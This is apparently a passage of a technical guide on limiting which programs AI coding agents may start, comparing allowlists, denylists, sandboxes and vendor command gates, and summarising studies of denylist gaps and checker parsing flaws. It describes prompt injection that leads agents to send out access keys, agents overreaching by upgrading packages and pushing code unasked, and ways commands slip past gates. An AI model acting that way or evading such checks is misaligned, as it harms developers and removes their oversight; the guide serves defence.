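# Restricting the programs AI agents can run on developer machines and in CI

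## How AI agents run programs, and who decides whether a program may start

An AI coding agent is software that lets a language model read files, edit them and run programs on a computer while working on a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. To find out whether a change works, an agent has to compile the code or run the tests, which means starting other programs, such as test runners, package managers and version-control tools. These programs can also delete files, send data over the network or publish a release. One way to contain an agent is therefore to limit which programs it may start. The limit can apply on a developer's own machine (a workstation) or in a continuous integration (CI) job. CI is the practice of building and testing each change as it arrives, and a CI job is an automated run that builds, tests or publishes code, usually on a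 temporary machine.

### From a request to a running program

When a developer working on a JavaScript project types "run the tests", the agent's software puts the request into a prompt with descriptions of the available tools and sends it to the model. According to Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which the software carries out. The software then adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a message for the user. One of Codex's tools is a shell tool, which takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. The model itself produces only text. *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a University of Vermont help page, likewise explains that in Claude Code the model requests a tool and the tool acts on the machine.

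In this case the model will probably propose the command `npm test`. (npm is the package manager that comes with Node.js, the usual way to run JavaScript outside a browser.) Before anything runs, the agent's software can check the proposed command and allow it, refuse it or ask the developer. This check is the command gate. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's Manual mode shows the developer the description "Run the test suite", the command itself and choices that include approving it once, approving it and no longer being asked about commands that begin the same way, and refusing it. Developers can also write rules that make these decisions in advance. Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules, so an instruction in the prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the software allows.

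After approval, the software passes the text to a shell, an interpreter that reads a command line and starts the programs named in it. An interpreter is a program that carries out instructions supplied as text, as Python does with a file of Python code. When Bash, a shell common on Linux, reads `npm test`, it looks for a program called npm and has the operating system start it. Some programs, such as the version-control program Git, are binaries, which are compiled program files that the operating system can start directly.

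On Linux, the request is a system call named execve. According to Linux man-pages' *execve(2)*, the file must be either a binary or a script whose first line names an interpreter. For a script, the system starts the interpreter and gives it the script's name. npm is a script, so the system starts Node.js, which runs npm's code. The system can also refuse the request, for instance because the user doesn't have permission to execute the file. Execution control adds further grounds for refusal, which the operating system checks each time any process tries to start a program.

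The command `npm test` tells npm to run the command that the project has stored under the name "test" in its package file. According to npm's documentation, npm runs this stored command through a new shell, by default `/bin/sh` on Unix-like systems and `cmd.exe` on Windows. In the documentation's example, the stored command starts a test runner called tap, which came with one of the project's dependencies. The test runner loads the test files, and in a larger project it may also start a browser or a database.

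Each of these later programs is a child process, a program started by another program whose restrictions it normally inherits. The second shell is a child of npm, and tap is a child of the second shell. One approved line of eight characters has led to at least four program starts: Bash, Node.js running npm, the second shell, and the test runner. The output then returns to the agent's software, and the model reads it and proposes the next step.

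### Where a rule can act

In this example, the command gate acts once, on the text `npm test`, before the first shell starts. Execution control acts every time a program starts. Neither is fully satisfactory. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that once control passes to a subprocess, the agent's software can neither see into it nor direct it. Anthropic likewise warns that a rule on command text is not a security boundary around the program. The developer has also approved only a name. The project's package file determines what that name does, and the file can change between approvals.

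The operating system, by contrast, can check all four starts, but it has no record of the request behind them. It can detect that Node.js is starting, but it is much harder to determine from the program file alone whether Node.js is about to run a test suite or something hostile. Interpreters therefore need separate treatment.

At either point, the rule is usually a list. An allowlist contains the programs that may run, and any other program is refused or referred for approval. If the list contains only Git, Node.js, npm and the shells they depend on, a file-transfer program does not start without somebody's consent. A denylist contains the programs that may not run, and any other program is permitted or referred for approval. If the list contains only a disk-formatting tool, the file-transfer program runs.

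Lists of this kind are much older than coding agents, and security staff call the practice application control. The Australian Signals Directorate (2011), an Australian government agency, first published its guidance on it in June of that year. In the United States, *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) set out the method for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mainly as a defence against malware. Antivirus software blocks only what it recognises as bad, whereas a whitelist, the older word for an allowlist, blocks everything the organisation does not know to be good, including malware that nobody has seen before. The guide also describes a "graylist" for software of unsettled status, which might lead to a question to the user, much as an agent's command gate does now. It recommends a trial in a monitoring mode, or audit mode, in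 which a rule records matches without blocking them. The Australian Signals Directorate's current guidance has four steps: identify the approved applications, write rules for them, maintain the rules under change management, and validate them at least once a year. The Directorate accepts rules based on a content hash (a fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, which stays the same when someone renames or moves the file), on the publisher's certificate, or on a file's path if permissions prevent tampering there. It does not accept rules based on file names, because they are too easy to change. The mechanism carries over to agents fairly well, but the threat is different. Malware tends to arrive as a new file, while an agent can do most of its damage with Git, Node.js and other programs that any developer's allowlist would have to contain. Windows already has a version of this problem, because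 attackers misuse Microsoft's own programs and most allowlists approve them by default, so the Directorate recommends adding a Microsoft blocklist to the allowlist.

A sandbox, by contrast, uses operating-system limits to restrict the files, network and privileges that a running program and its child processes can use. In Claude Code's sandbox, for example, a command can by default write only inside the current working directory. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex's sandbox also applies to the programs the agent runs, such as Git, package managers and test runners.

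A sandbox that covers every child process reduces the need for lists of programs, but only where it is present and strict, and often it is not. NVIDIA expects operating-system restrictions to make blocks on individual commands redundant, though still useful as a second layer if someone has misconfigured the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code's sandbox does not run on native Windows, and its default settings leave cloud and SSH credential files readable. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default fails open, which means it shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. An administrator can change the setting so that it fails closed and work stops. A list can also keep a session from starting programs it does not need, such as a deployment tool in a session that only runs tests, whatever files and addresses the session may use.

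### What the restriction guards against

The most common danger is a mistaken destructive command. For example, an agent clearing a build folder might get the directory wrong and delete a week of uncommitted work. Anthropic evidently plans for this, since a command to delete the home directory or critical system directories still brings up a prompt even in the mode where sandboxed commands run without approval. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides, shows the settings on the instructor's own laptop, which automatically approve every shell command apart from about twenty denials for well-known disasters, such as formatting a disk or overwriting shared history. The slides describe the denials as guardrails against accidents and advise students not to start from this configuration. The instructor relies mainly on keeping everything of value on a remote server and reviewing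 each change. A short denylist with good backups is a defensible protection against accidents, since an agent that makes a mistake isn't trying to get past the list.

Prompt injection is text placed in material that an agent reads so that the agent follows an outsider's instructions. For example, an agent looking into a failing test might open the notes that came with a dependency and find an instruction to gather access keys and send them to some address. NVIDIA regards prompt injection as the primary threat to coding agents. Its red team, which attacks the company's AI systems before others do, says the injected text could arrive in malicious repositories, pull requests, Git histories, the instruction files that agents load at the start of a session, and replies from connected tool servers. Because an adversary chooses the resulting command, possibly with a good idea of what a typical denylist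 contains, the twenty denials that worked well against accidents are much less effective here.

An agent can exceed its assigned scope without an attacker or an error, even when every command does exactly what the agent intended. Suppose a developer asks an agent only to run the tests, and they fail because a package is out of date. The agent might upgrade the package, alter the database to match and push the result to the shared repository. Agents are useful partly because they look for another way when something fails, and products allow this. When the sandbox blocks a command in Claude Code, the model can retry it outside the sandbox if the user approves, unless an administrator has disabled that option. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's internal policy, under which everyday low-risk actions proceed without interruption and higher-risk actions stop for review. A list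 of programs can implement such a policy, for example by requiring a person to review every use of a deployment tool.

An agent usually runs under the developer's account, which makes these dangers more serious than they would be if it had its own account with few rights. NVIDIA notes that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions and entitlements as the user. On Linux, a child process inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs, according to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*. The test runner started through `npm test` therefore has the developer's access to files, and so does anything it starts. Ordinary file permissions depend on the account, so they cannot separate a command the developer typed from one the agent proposed. A mistaken deletion can hit any file the developer can delete. An injected instruction can make the agent read SSH keys, API tokens and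 unpublished source code. An agent that overreaches can push or deploy code with the developer's stored credentials.

Asking the developer to approve every command does not remove the problem. NVIDIA warns that people who see prompts all day get used to them and begin to approve them without reading.

### Workstations and CI jobs

Developer workstations and CI machines call for different restrictions. A workstation stays in service for years, accumulates credentials, and in practice is configured by one person. Its tools change whenever the developer tries a new compiler or a dependency brings its own binary, so an allowlist that was complete may block legitimate work within days. Some files on a workstation run automatically when the user opens a terminal, and an attacker who can alter one of them can make a program start again every day. This is part of why NVIDIA wants agents unable to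 write outside the project folder. One advantage of a workstation is that somebody is usually at the keyboard to answer a question.

A CI job typically starts on a fresh machine, runs a sequence of commands that the project keeps under version control, and ends within minutes or hours, after which the CI service discards the machine. If a command deletes files there by mistake, rerunning the job may be enough to recover. Sedgewick and colleagues judged application control more practical on hosts with central management and a consistent workload. They wrote in 2015 about office computers and servers, but their description fits a CI job much better than it fits a developer's laptop. An agent in the job makes the sequence less predictable, though the tools it needs for a given task should still vary less than a developer's do. Often nobody is watching the job, so any rule that would prompt a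 person for approval on a workstation must be set in advance to allow or block the program.

The secrets differ too, and in this respect a CI job can be more dangerous than a developer machine. A job that releases software often holds a token for publishing under the project's name. An agent following an injected instruction could use that token to put an attacker's code into the next version that users install. CI jobs also commonly process pull requests, some of them from strangers, and NVIDIA lists pull requests among the sources of injected text. Organisations that run their own CI machines sometimes keep the same machine running between jobs instead of starting fresh, so whatever one job leaves behind can affect a later job that holds the publishing token.

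## Choosing between an allowlist and a denylist

A list for an agent works better if you start with the harms you want to prevent and then identify the programs that can cause them. Whether an allowlist or a denylist can work depends largely on how many programs can cause a particular harm and whether the project needs any of them. People writing their first list tend to start instead with the programs they already fear, usually beginning with the command that deletes files.

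### From a harm to a list of programs

Suppose a team maintains a web application with a Python server and a Node.js front end. The database password sits in a `.env` file, and the team worries that an agent will leak it. The next step is to translate this harm into effects, which are events on the machine that an observer could check. Leaking the password involves two effects: a program prints the file's contents, and a program sends data to an outside address. Similarly, losing a week's work becomes deleting or overwriting files that aren't committed to Git, and an unwanted release becomes an upload to a package registry.

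The last step is to list the programs on the machine that can produce each effect. Programs with very different purposes can have the same effect, so someone who considers only their purposes will miss some. Effects are also easy to test. If the team isn't sure whether a program can delete a file, someone can try it on a dummy file.

A typical project has too many programs to consider one at a time, so it helps to sort them into groups first.

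| Group | Typical programs | Effects to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | `cat`, `head`, `tail`, `less`, `more`, `grep` | Printing secrets |
| Editors | Black and Prettier, which rewrite code in a standard layout | Overwriting files |
| Build tools | The TypeScript compiler, `make`, the test runner pytest | Running project code, replacing output files |
| Package managers | `pip`, `npm` | Bringing in outsiders' code; with `npm`, also publishing |
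| Network clients | `curl`, `ssh` | Sending data out, fetching new programs |
| Interpreters | Python, Node.js, Bash | Anything the account permits |
| Privilege tools | `sudo`, `su` | Removing the limits of the account |

A program belongs in every group whose effects it can produce. Git, for example, changes files and also sends commits to a server. Two public catalogues, GTFOBins for Unix-like systems and LOLBAS for Windows, can help classify programs whose other abilities are less obvious. Both describe standard programs that attackers misuse once they have access to a machine. Neither would make a good denylist, because both include programs that developers need every day. A program that isn't listed may still be harmful.

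A list works better against some groups of programs than others. A project seldom needs privilege tools, so a team can block them with little disruption. Programs that read files are the hardest to restrict this way. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has a built-in set of commands that it treats as read-only, including `cat`, `head`, `tail` and `grep`, and ordinarily runs without a prompt. Users cannot edit the set, but they can add a rule that blocks one of its commands or restores the prompt. The default is sensible for source code, since an agent that had to ask before reading each file would be close to useless. But the same commands can also print a file that contains a password. The harm depends on which file the program opens, so the team would do better to protect that file, or keep the password off the machine, than to try to block every program that can read it.

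### What happens when a list is incomplete

Let *H* be the set of commands, including their arguments, that would produce the harmful effect on a given machine, and let *W* be the set of commands the project's work requires. Allowlists and denylists both consist of rules, each of which matches some commands.

- With a denylist, *D* is the set of commands that at least one rule matches. The command gate refuses any command in *D* and lets every other command run.
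- With an allowlist, *A* is the set of commands that at least one rule matches. The gate lets any command in *A* run and refuses every other command.

With either list, the agent's software may refer commands that aren't on the list to a person. Without such referrals, a denylist prevents the harm if *D* contains all of *H*, and it doesn't block work if *D* and *W* share no commands. An allowlist prevents the harm if *A* and *H* share no commands, and it doesn't block work if *A* contains all of *W*.

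Allowlists and denylists differ in how they treat commands that the author didn't think of, and no author can think of every command. A denylist lets these commands run, including harmful ones. An allowlist blocks them, so if a necessary command is missing, work stops until somebody adds it. If an author could anticipate every command, the choice wouldn't matter, because a denylist of everything outside the allowlist would give the same decisions.

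These errors also differ in how soon anyone notices them. If an allowlist lacks the program that compiles the stylesheets, a developer finds out the same day. A denylist that lacks a program that can delete files may cause no trouble for years, and the team may take that as evidence that the list is complete. Teams therefore tend to correct an allowlist through ordinary use, but they usually correct a denylist after an incident or a deliberate search for gaps. New software widens this difference because each package a developer installs may add commands to *H*, and a denylist permits them until someone edits the list.

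An allowlist needs upkeep. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that if the list identifies programs by content hash, a program may no longer match its entry after a security update, and the control then blocks it. Many products let an administrator name a trusted updater, such as the patch management service, whose new files are added to the list automatically. This saves work, but anyone who controls the updater can then add programs to the list.

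An allowlist or denylist can separate harmful commands (*H*) from necessary ones (*W*) only if the commands themselves differ, but the same command can belong to both sets. For example, installing a project's dependencies is part of ordinary work, but if an attacker compromises one of those dependencies, the same install command does harm. Blocking the command would prevent the attack but also stop work on the project.

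### Deny, ask and allow together

Most agents let users combine the two lists and ask for approval before running a command that neither list covers. Claude Code checks its rules in the order deny, ask, allow, and applies the first one that matches. According to Anthropic, a more specific rule gets no priority. If a team denies every command of `aws`, Amazon's cloud tool, and then allows the one that lists stored files, Claude Code still blocks it. A team that wants an exception has to write a narrower denial. This is inconvenient, but it prevents a developer who clicks "don't ask again" in a hurry from overriding a denial the team agreed on.

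According to OpenAI's *Rules*, a documentation page that marks the feature as experimental, Codex rules use the decisions "forbidden", "prompt" and "allow", and Codex applies the strictest one that matches. "Allow" lets a command run outside the sandbox without a prompt, so adding a program to the allowlist can remove a protection that would otherwise have applied. A general-purpose interpreter is about the worst program to add. OpenAI also advises rule writers to name an alternative when they forbid a command. This is especially useful for agents, because an agent that meets a bare refusal may well look for another way to do the same thing.

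*VIGIL* (2026) describes an IT-support agent for office computers that also has the same three kinds of rules. The agent must refuse some actions outright, such as formatting the system disk, creating user accounts and deleting firewall rules. It may list running processes freely, but it needs the user's approval to stop a process or install a program. The refused actions are either irreversible or weaken the machine's security, and a support agent would rarely need them, so they suit a denylist.

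The weak part of the arrangement is the "ask" rule, which only postpones a decision. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave 113 people a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of them outside what the user had requested. One group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133 when asked. The group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who had set no rules and judged each action as it arrived. Yan deliberately recruited people without a software background, and their rules covered everyday consequences, so the figures may not carry over to developers and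 shell commands. But developers also get tired of prompts, and a list that sends most commands to a person is only as reliable as that person's attention, so it is worth settling as many cases as possible in advance.

Vendors make only modest security claims for these lists. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a simple allowlist among its run modes. Cursor's *Agent Security* calls these modes "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

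### How complete real denylists are

*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) provides the best measurement of how often denylists have gaps. It covers 1,709 denylists from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or the open-source agent OpenCode. The lists contain 13,332 rules in total, or about eight each.

One of the lists serves as a running example. Its six rules refuse `cat`, `head`, `tail`, `less`, `more` and `grep` whenever the command mentions a file with `.env` in its name. The rules are evidently meant to stop agents from printing these files, but other programs on an ordinary Linux system can print them too. In Chen and Lin's terms, a list blocks an operation fully if its rules match every command on the machine that performs it, and incompletely if they match at least one such command but miss at least one other. In the notation above, incomplete blocking means that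 *D* contains some but not all of *H*.

To find the gaps, they built a tool called ShellSieve, which covers seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. For each program on a test machine, a language model reads the documentation and proposes arguments that might make the program perform one of these operations. ShellSieve then runs the proposal in a sandbox and checks the effect. To test reading, it plants a token in a file and looks for it in the program's output, and to test deletion, it checks that the file is gone. When a proposal fails, the model receives the error message and can try again, up to five times. The program has to produce the effect without help from other commands. ShellSieve tests the commands on each denylist in the same way to find out which operations the list blocks, then looks for unlisted programs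 that perform the same operations.

Every reported gap has worked in a real execution, so a model that invents a nonexistent option can miss real gaps but cannot create a false finding. The evaluation took three hours and $25 of model use, so defenders and attackers could both afford to repeat it on their own machines.

Of the lists that block a given operation at all, between 69.0% and 98.6% block it incompletely, depending on the operation. The proportion stayed above 44.4% when Chen and Lin grouped the projects by popularity and above 46.2% when they grouped them by agent. The most popular projects did best for four of the seven operations, but this is weak evidence because only 11 lists came from projects with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub. Lists maintained by experts can also be incomplete. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a model reviews actions in the user's place, and a built-in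 list specifies code-running commands that the user's own allowlist may not approve silently. Chen and Lin found that this list omitted at least one standard utility that can also run code, and they reported the omission to Anthropic.

#### Why authors leave gaps

The evidence supports two explanations for the gaps, ignorance and versatility, though not equally well. Chen and Lin use "ignorance" to mean that the people who write the lists have never heard of many of the programs. They ranked the programs by popularity, using Debian's public statistics on how many people install each package, and found that less popular programs were more likely to be missing from a list. The pattern was clear for every operation except deletion, where popularity made hardly any difference.

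The versatility explanation is that authors deliberately leave a program off a denylist because it also has innocent uses. Programs that perform more than one of the seven operations escaped a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for programs that perform only one. The difference is statistically significant, but the effect is small by the usual convention (a Cliff's delta of 0.30). The comparison is also biased, because a program that can both copy and read can escape both lists that block copying and lists that block reading, so it would collect more escapes even if no author had left it out deliberately. The explanation is plausible, since people don't want to ban many of the tools they use, but this test is weak evidence of what authors intended.

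The data did not support a third idea, that a program's harmful ability hides behind an unrelated purpose. Chen and Lin checked the programs against TLDR pages, short community-written summaries of what each command commonly does. If hidden abilities were the main cause, gaps should be more common among programs whose summaries don't mention the harmful operation. Instead, 40.1% of the programs whose summaries mention it were gaps, compared with 5.7% of the rest. Most of what authors miss is therefore documented, but in programs they never thought to look up.

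#### What a repair would take

Since the information is available, an author could in principle add every missing program to a denylist. The following table shows how many more commands a denylist would need to fully block each operation on the test machine.

| Operation | Fewest | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Creating a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Writing to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
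| Deleting a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copying a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Changing ownership | 7 | 11 | 12 |
| Changing permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |

At the average burden, a list that names six readers would need another 217 commands, for a total of 223, so it contains about 2.7% of what it needs. The share is 2.9% with the lowest figure in the table and 2.6% with the highest. Doubling the list to twelve commands would raise the share at the average burden to about one in nineteen.

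The six rules may stop most accidental leaks but almost no deliberate attempts, so the 2.7% figure does not measure the share of leaks they prevent. An agent that opens the password file by accident will most likely use `cat` or `grep`, the commands people and models normally use, and the list blocks both. An attacker who can choose the command can read the file with any of the other 217.

The table also shows where a complete denylist is feasible. Blocking three additional commands for changing permissions would take an afternoon, but blocking more than two hundred that can read a file is impractical, particularly since many of them must be programs the project uses. Even when there are only a few commands to add, someone has to repeat the search whenever new software is installed.

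#### How far the result reaches

Chen and Lin assume an adversary who knows the list and can dictate the agent's commands, for example through prompt injection. Projects often keep the list in a public repository, so it is fair to assume the adversary knows it. It is a stronger assumption that the adversary can dictate commands, because a model may refuse or ignore an injected instruction, and the study doesn't measure how often it does. The result therefore describes how much protection the list adds when the model has failed to resist.

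The study also has to infer what each denylist was meant to prevent. It assumes that someone who blocks one way of deleting a file meant to block deletion. This is surely right for the `.env` example. But someone who bans a single notorious command may only want to prevent a familiar accident, and may know that other programs can delete files. The study would count that list as incomplete even though it does what its writer intended.

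Other limits make the figures too low. The count includes only the gaps the model proposed, so the true number can only be higher. The study covers file operations but not network operations, although sending data out is often the effect that matters most. It assumes that the gate reads every command correctly, so any misread commands would add to the figures. It also uses one Debian 13.5 system with the default tools, whereas a developer's machine normally has many more programs installed. The numbers would be different on Windows or macOS and should not be applied there.

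The repair figures are inconsistent. The comparison of versatile and single-purpose programs covers only 144 commands in total, fewer than the 217 that a list supposedly lacks for reading alone, and Chen and Lin don't explain the difference. The 217 is therefore best treated as a rough estimate, but the conclusion would hold even if the true number were fifty, because a list of six would still be badly incomplete.

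### The case for each list

A team can write a short denylist in ten minutes, the list interrupts almost nobody, and it catches the accidents that people remember for years. It also suits a team that has just started using agents, because that team doesn't yet know what programs its agents will need and so can't write a good allowlist. In Help Net Security's interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, the chief technology officer of KloudStax, accepts a short list of outright refusals as a reasonable first step for a new team.

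A denylist works best for commands that can't be undone and that the project never needs, such as formatting a disk or, for most teams, rewriting the shared history of the main branch. Reading a file meets neither condition, and blocking one program that reads files makes the team feel safer than the figures above justify. A denylist should also be short, because a list of eighty commands is harder to maintain and explain than a list of eight, and barely stronger against an adversary.

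Once an agent has access to a terminal, though, Thakker prefers an allowlist. He argues that the agent will eventually hit on a harmful command that nobody thought to put on a denylist. His allowlist permits the project's build, test and format tools, its linters (which check code for likely mistakes), read-only Git commands, and edits within the repository. Anything else requires approval. This is one practitioner's judgement and he offers no measurements, but it fits what Chen and Lin found. A developer can finish an allowlist because a project uses a limited set of programs, most of which its build files already name. A colleague can review the list in a few minutes, and it blocks unfamiliar programs by default, including new malware.

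The drawback of an allowlist is that it interrupts work. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under increasingly strict security policies. Under the strictest, 675 of 2,051 trials ran into at least one refusal, although the policies restricted network access, privileges and files rather than using a list of programs. Sedgewick and colleagues tell organisations to expect to need trained staff to maintain an allowlist, much as they would for antivirus software. A small team has no such staff, and may end up approving whatever program people last complained about.

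The more serious objection is that an allowlist admits everything its programs can do. A list that includes Python in effect allows every Python program the agent could write. The same applies to Node.js, Bash and package managers that run code from the packages they install, and a Python and Node.js project cannot leave these off. In the notation above, *A* may have only fifteen names and still contain a large part of *H*. Permitting only certain arguments helps with some programs, as when Thakker allows Git only for reading. But Anthropic warns that rules that try to constrain arguments are fragile, and no set of permitted arguments for a general-purpose interpreter makes it possible to predict much about what the program will do.

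This objection is right, and it reduces what anyone should expect from an allowlist by itself. If the list includes an unconfined interpreter, it does little more than inconvenience a capable adversary. The list still helps in two ways. It stops the agent from casually using a deployment tool or network client that the task doesn't require, which prevents a good deal of ordinary overreach. Unlike a denylist, it also leaves a finite set of programs to examine, perhaps fifteen instead of every program on the machine, and somebody can then confine those with a sandbox or examine them one by one.

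Some harms are better handled without a list of programs. Many programs can send data off the machine, and the project needs several of them, but the addresses they should contact may be few. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the network rules in Codex start from permitted destinations, and an exact host name in a rule matches only that host. A rule that permits all hosts turns this back into a denylist, because every public address is then reachable unless a rule denies it. Thakker similarly argues, about his own ten lines, that protection of the main branch belongs in the version-control system, network rules in the firewall, and access to credentials in the identity system, where they hold even if the agent finds a way around the command policy. An approved address can still receive data that should have stayed on the machine, so he also wants a person's approval before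 an agent that has read untrusted material sends anything out.

### Choosing by environment and threat

The choice depends mostly on whether a dangerous command would come from an honest mistake or from an outsider, how often the set of necessary programs changes, and whether someone is available to approve commands. A short denylist is enough to prevent many honest mistakes, but if an outsider can choose the command, the system should block unlisted programs by default, or at least ask before running them. Blocking by default is practical only where the set of necessary programs stays fairly constant.

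Sedgewick and colleagues reached similar conclusions for ordinary computers. They judged allowlists generally infeasible on standalone machines that nobody manages centrally, but strongly recommended them for specialised, high-risk machines where security matters more than convenience. For the managed office computers in between, they advised organisations to weigh the benefit against the disruption. A freelancer's laptop resembles the standalone machine, while a CI job that holds a publishing token has most of the features of the high-risk one.

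The table below applies this reasoning to agents. "Ask" appears only for workstations because usually nobody is available to answer a prompt during a CI job. If two rows fit the same machine, the stricter one should apply.

| Where the agent runs | Main danger | List of programs | Unlisted programs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal workstation, the developer's own code | Accidents | Short denylist of irreversible commands | Allow | Backups and frequent commits |
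| Workstation in a team new to agents | Accidents and overreach | Short denylist, with questions before publishing or deploying | Allow, and record which programs run | Protected branches |
| Workstation with access to live systems | Overreach | Allowlist of routine tools, with questions before any deployment or database change | Ask | A separate account with few rights |
| Workstation where the agent reads outsiders' material | Prompt injection | Allowlist of the project's tools | Ask | A sandbox around interpreters, and secrets out of reach |
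| CI job on the team's own changes, without release credentials | Accidents and overreach | Allowlist taken from the job's known steps | Refuse | A fresh machine for each run |
| CI job on strangers' pull requests | Prompt injection | Narrow allowlist | Refuse | No secrets, and approved network destinations only |
| CI job that holds a publishing token | An attacker's code in a release | The shortest allowlist that completes the release | Refuse | A separate job for the agent, without the token |

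## Checking a command before the shell runs it

A command gate has to decide whether to let a command run based on its text. Suppose a team's rules let its agent run `npm test` freely but require approval for `git push`, which sends changes to the shared repository. The agent proposes `npm test && git push`, which tells the shell to run the tests and push if they pass.

### From a line of text to a decision

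Gates differ in detail, but the steps are much the same from one agent to the next. Anthropic documents them for Claude Code:

1. The gate splits the line into separate commands. Claude Code does this at `&&` and `||`, semicolons, pipes, single ampersands and line breaks, so the example becomes `npm test` and `git push`.
2. It removes certain wrappers, which are programs that only run another command under some condition. `timeout 30 npm test`, for instance, stops the tests after 30 seconds, and Claude Code treats it as `npm test`.
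3. It compares each command with the rules. Here the first command matches the "allow" rule and the second matches the "ask" rule.
4. If a command matches several rules, precedence decides between them. Claude Code puts deny before ask, and ask before allow.
5. It combines the results. The line runs without a question only if every command in it may do so, and the developer therefore gets a prompt. If the team had denied `git push`, Claude Code would have refused the whole line, tests included.

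When Claude Code can't fully parse a command, it asks, and it always asks about a command longer than 10,000 characters.

Claude Code is stricter about applying allow rules than deny or ask rules, because a mistaken "allow" can do harm, while a mistaken "deny" usually only interrupts work. When a command starts by setting a variable, as in `NODE_ENV=test npm test`, an allow rule matches only if the variable belongs to a known-safe set, but a deny or ask rule matches whatever the variable is. Deny and ask rules in a project's own settings file apply at once, but allow rules there wait until the developer has agreed to trust the folder, because the file could come from a stranger's repository.

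### How three agents write their rules

In Claude Code, a rule for shell commands is a text pattern such as `Bash(git log *)`, where the star stands for any text, including spaces. The text before the star limits what the rule covers. `Bash(git log *)` lets the agent view the project's history, while `Bash(git *)` permits every Git command, including a push. A space before the star also matters, because `Bash(ls *)` covers only the file-listing program `ls`, while `Bash(ls*)` covers any program whose name begins with those two letters.

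Codex compares commands word by word instead of as a single string of text. A rule contains a list such as `["gh", "pr", "view"]`, the GitHub tool's command for viewing a pull request, and matches any command that begins with exactly those words. According to OpenAI, the person writing a rule can add examples that should and should not match, and Codex checks them when it loads the file. A badly written rule can then fail at startup, before an agent depends on it. Codex also has a test command that shows which rules a given line would match.

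Codex splits a script into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, a semicolon or a pipe. If the script contains a variable, a wildcard, a loop or a redirection (which sends output to a file or takes input from one), Codex treats the entire script as a single call to the shell and applies the rules to that call. A rule that allowed the shell itself, which a developer tired of prompts might well be tempted to add, would therefore permit all such scripts, whatever they contain.

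VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, has an agent that works through GitHub Copilot. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a setting that pairs a command name or pattern with "true" or "false". "True" lets the command run without asking for approval. "False" requires approval but doesn't block the command, so a team that copies its list of forbidden commands into this setting hasn't forbidden them. In Copilot sessions, some of these commands may even run without a prompt, because the software can approve read-only commands and sandboxed commands before it checks the rules.

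| | Claude Code | Codex | VS Code with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rule matches | The text of a command, with `*` for any text | The first words of a command | A command name or a pattern |
| Possible decisions | Deny, ask, allow | Forbidden, prompt, allow | Ask, approve |
| If rules conflict | Deny, then ask, then allow | The strictest wins | Ask wins |
| Effect of "allow" on the sandbox | None | The command runs outside it | None |
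| Vendor's caveat | Covers the usual form of a command, not every form | Experimental and may change | A convenience, not a security boundary |

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, ranks rules by priority number instead of always putting refusals first. Google's *Policy engine* explains that the rule with the highest number takes precedence. An administrator's rules always outrank a user's, but among the user's own rules, a permission with a high number overrides a refusal with a lower one. Someone who moves a set of rules from Claude Code to Gemini CLI therefore has to give the refusals the highest numbers to keep the same effect.

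Microsoft and Anthropic acknowledge that their rules can miss commands. Microsoft calls automatic approval in the terminal "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and warns that its parsers may fail to find every command in a line. Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule covers the form in which Claude usually writes a command, and may not match the same program in another form. OpenAI is more confident, saying that splitting scripts into separate commands prevents dangerous commands from getting through alongside safe ones, although Codex splits only simple scripts.

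### Why a matching name is not enough

Even if the gate splits the line correctly and finds the right rule, its decision rests on its own interpretation of the text, which the shell and the program each interpret afterwards. The shell replaces variables with their values and wildcards with file names, so the program may receive words that were not in the line the gate checked. The program, such as Git or a sorting program, then interprets those words by its own conventions, which Bash does not define. Some tools that people use to inspect files can also write files or start other programs when given certain arguments, so a rule that allows the tool by name may allow those uses too.

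Vendors handle some of these cases one at a time. In Claude Code, a general rule that allows `find`, a program that searches for files, doesn't cover its options for deleting files or running commands. Claude Code also asks before it runs a command that changes directory and then uses Git, because Git can run programs that the new directory supplies. Both exceptions are sensible, but a list of dangerous arguments is a denylist, and denylists tend to miss cases that nobody anticipated. To limit which websites an agent can reach, Anthropic suggests not relying on arguments. A team can instead deny the general download tools and have Claude fetch pages through a separate tool whose rules name the permitted domains. To enforce the limit reliably, the team also needs the sandbox's network rules.

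*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested how far a checker's interpretation of a command can differ from what the command does on the machine. Li gave each command to an agent's unmodified checker and separately to Bash in an isolated container, where monitoring tools recorded which programs started and which files changed. The checkers of all eight production agents allowed some commands whose effects the test policy prohibited. Li chose difficult commands, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work. Some of the faults had no patch when the preprint appeared. Li reported them privately on 22 November 2026 and withheld the details for a 90-day disclosure period, so it is worth installing agent updates promptly.

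### ShellPlan: one interpretation and no shell

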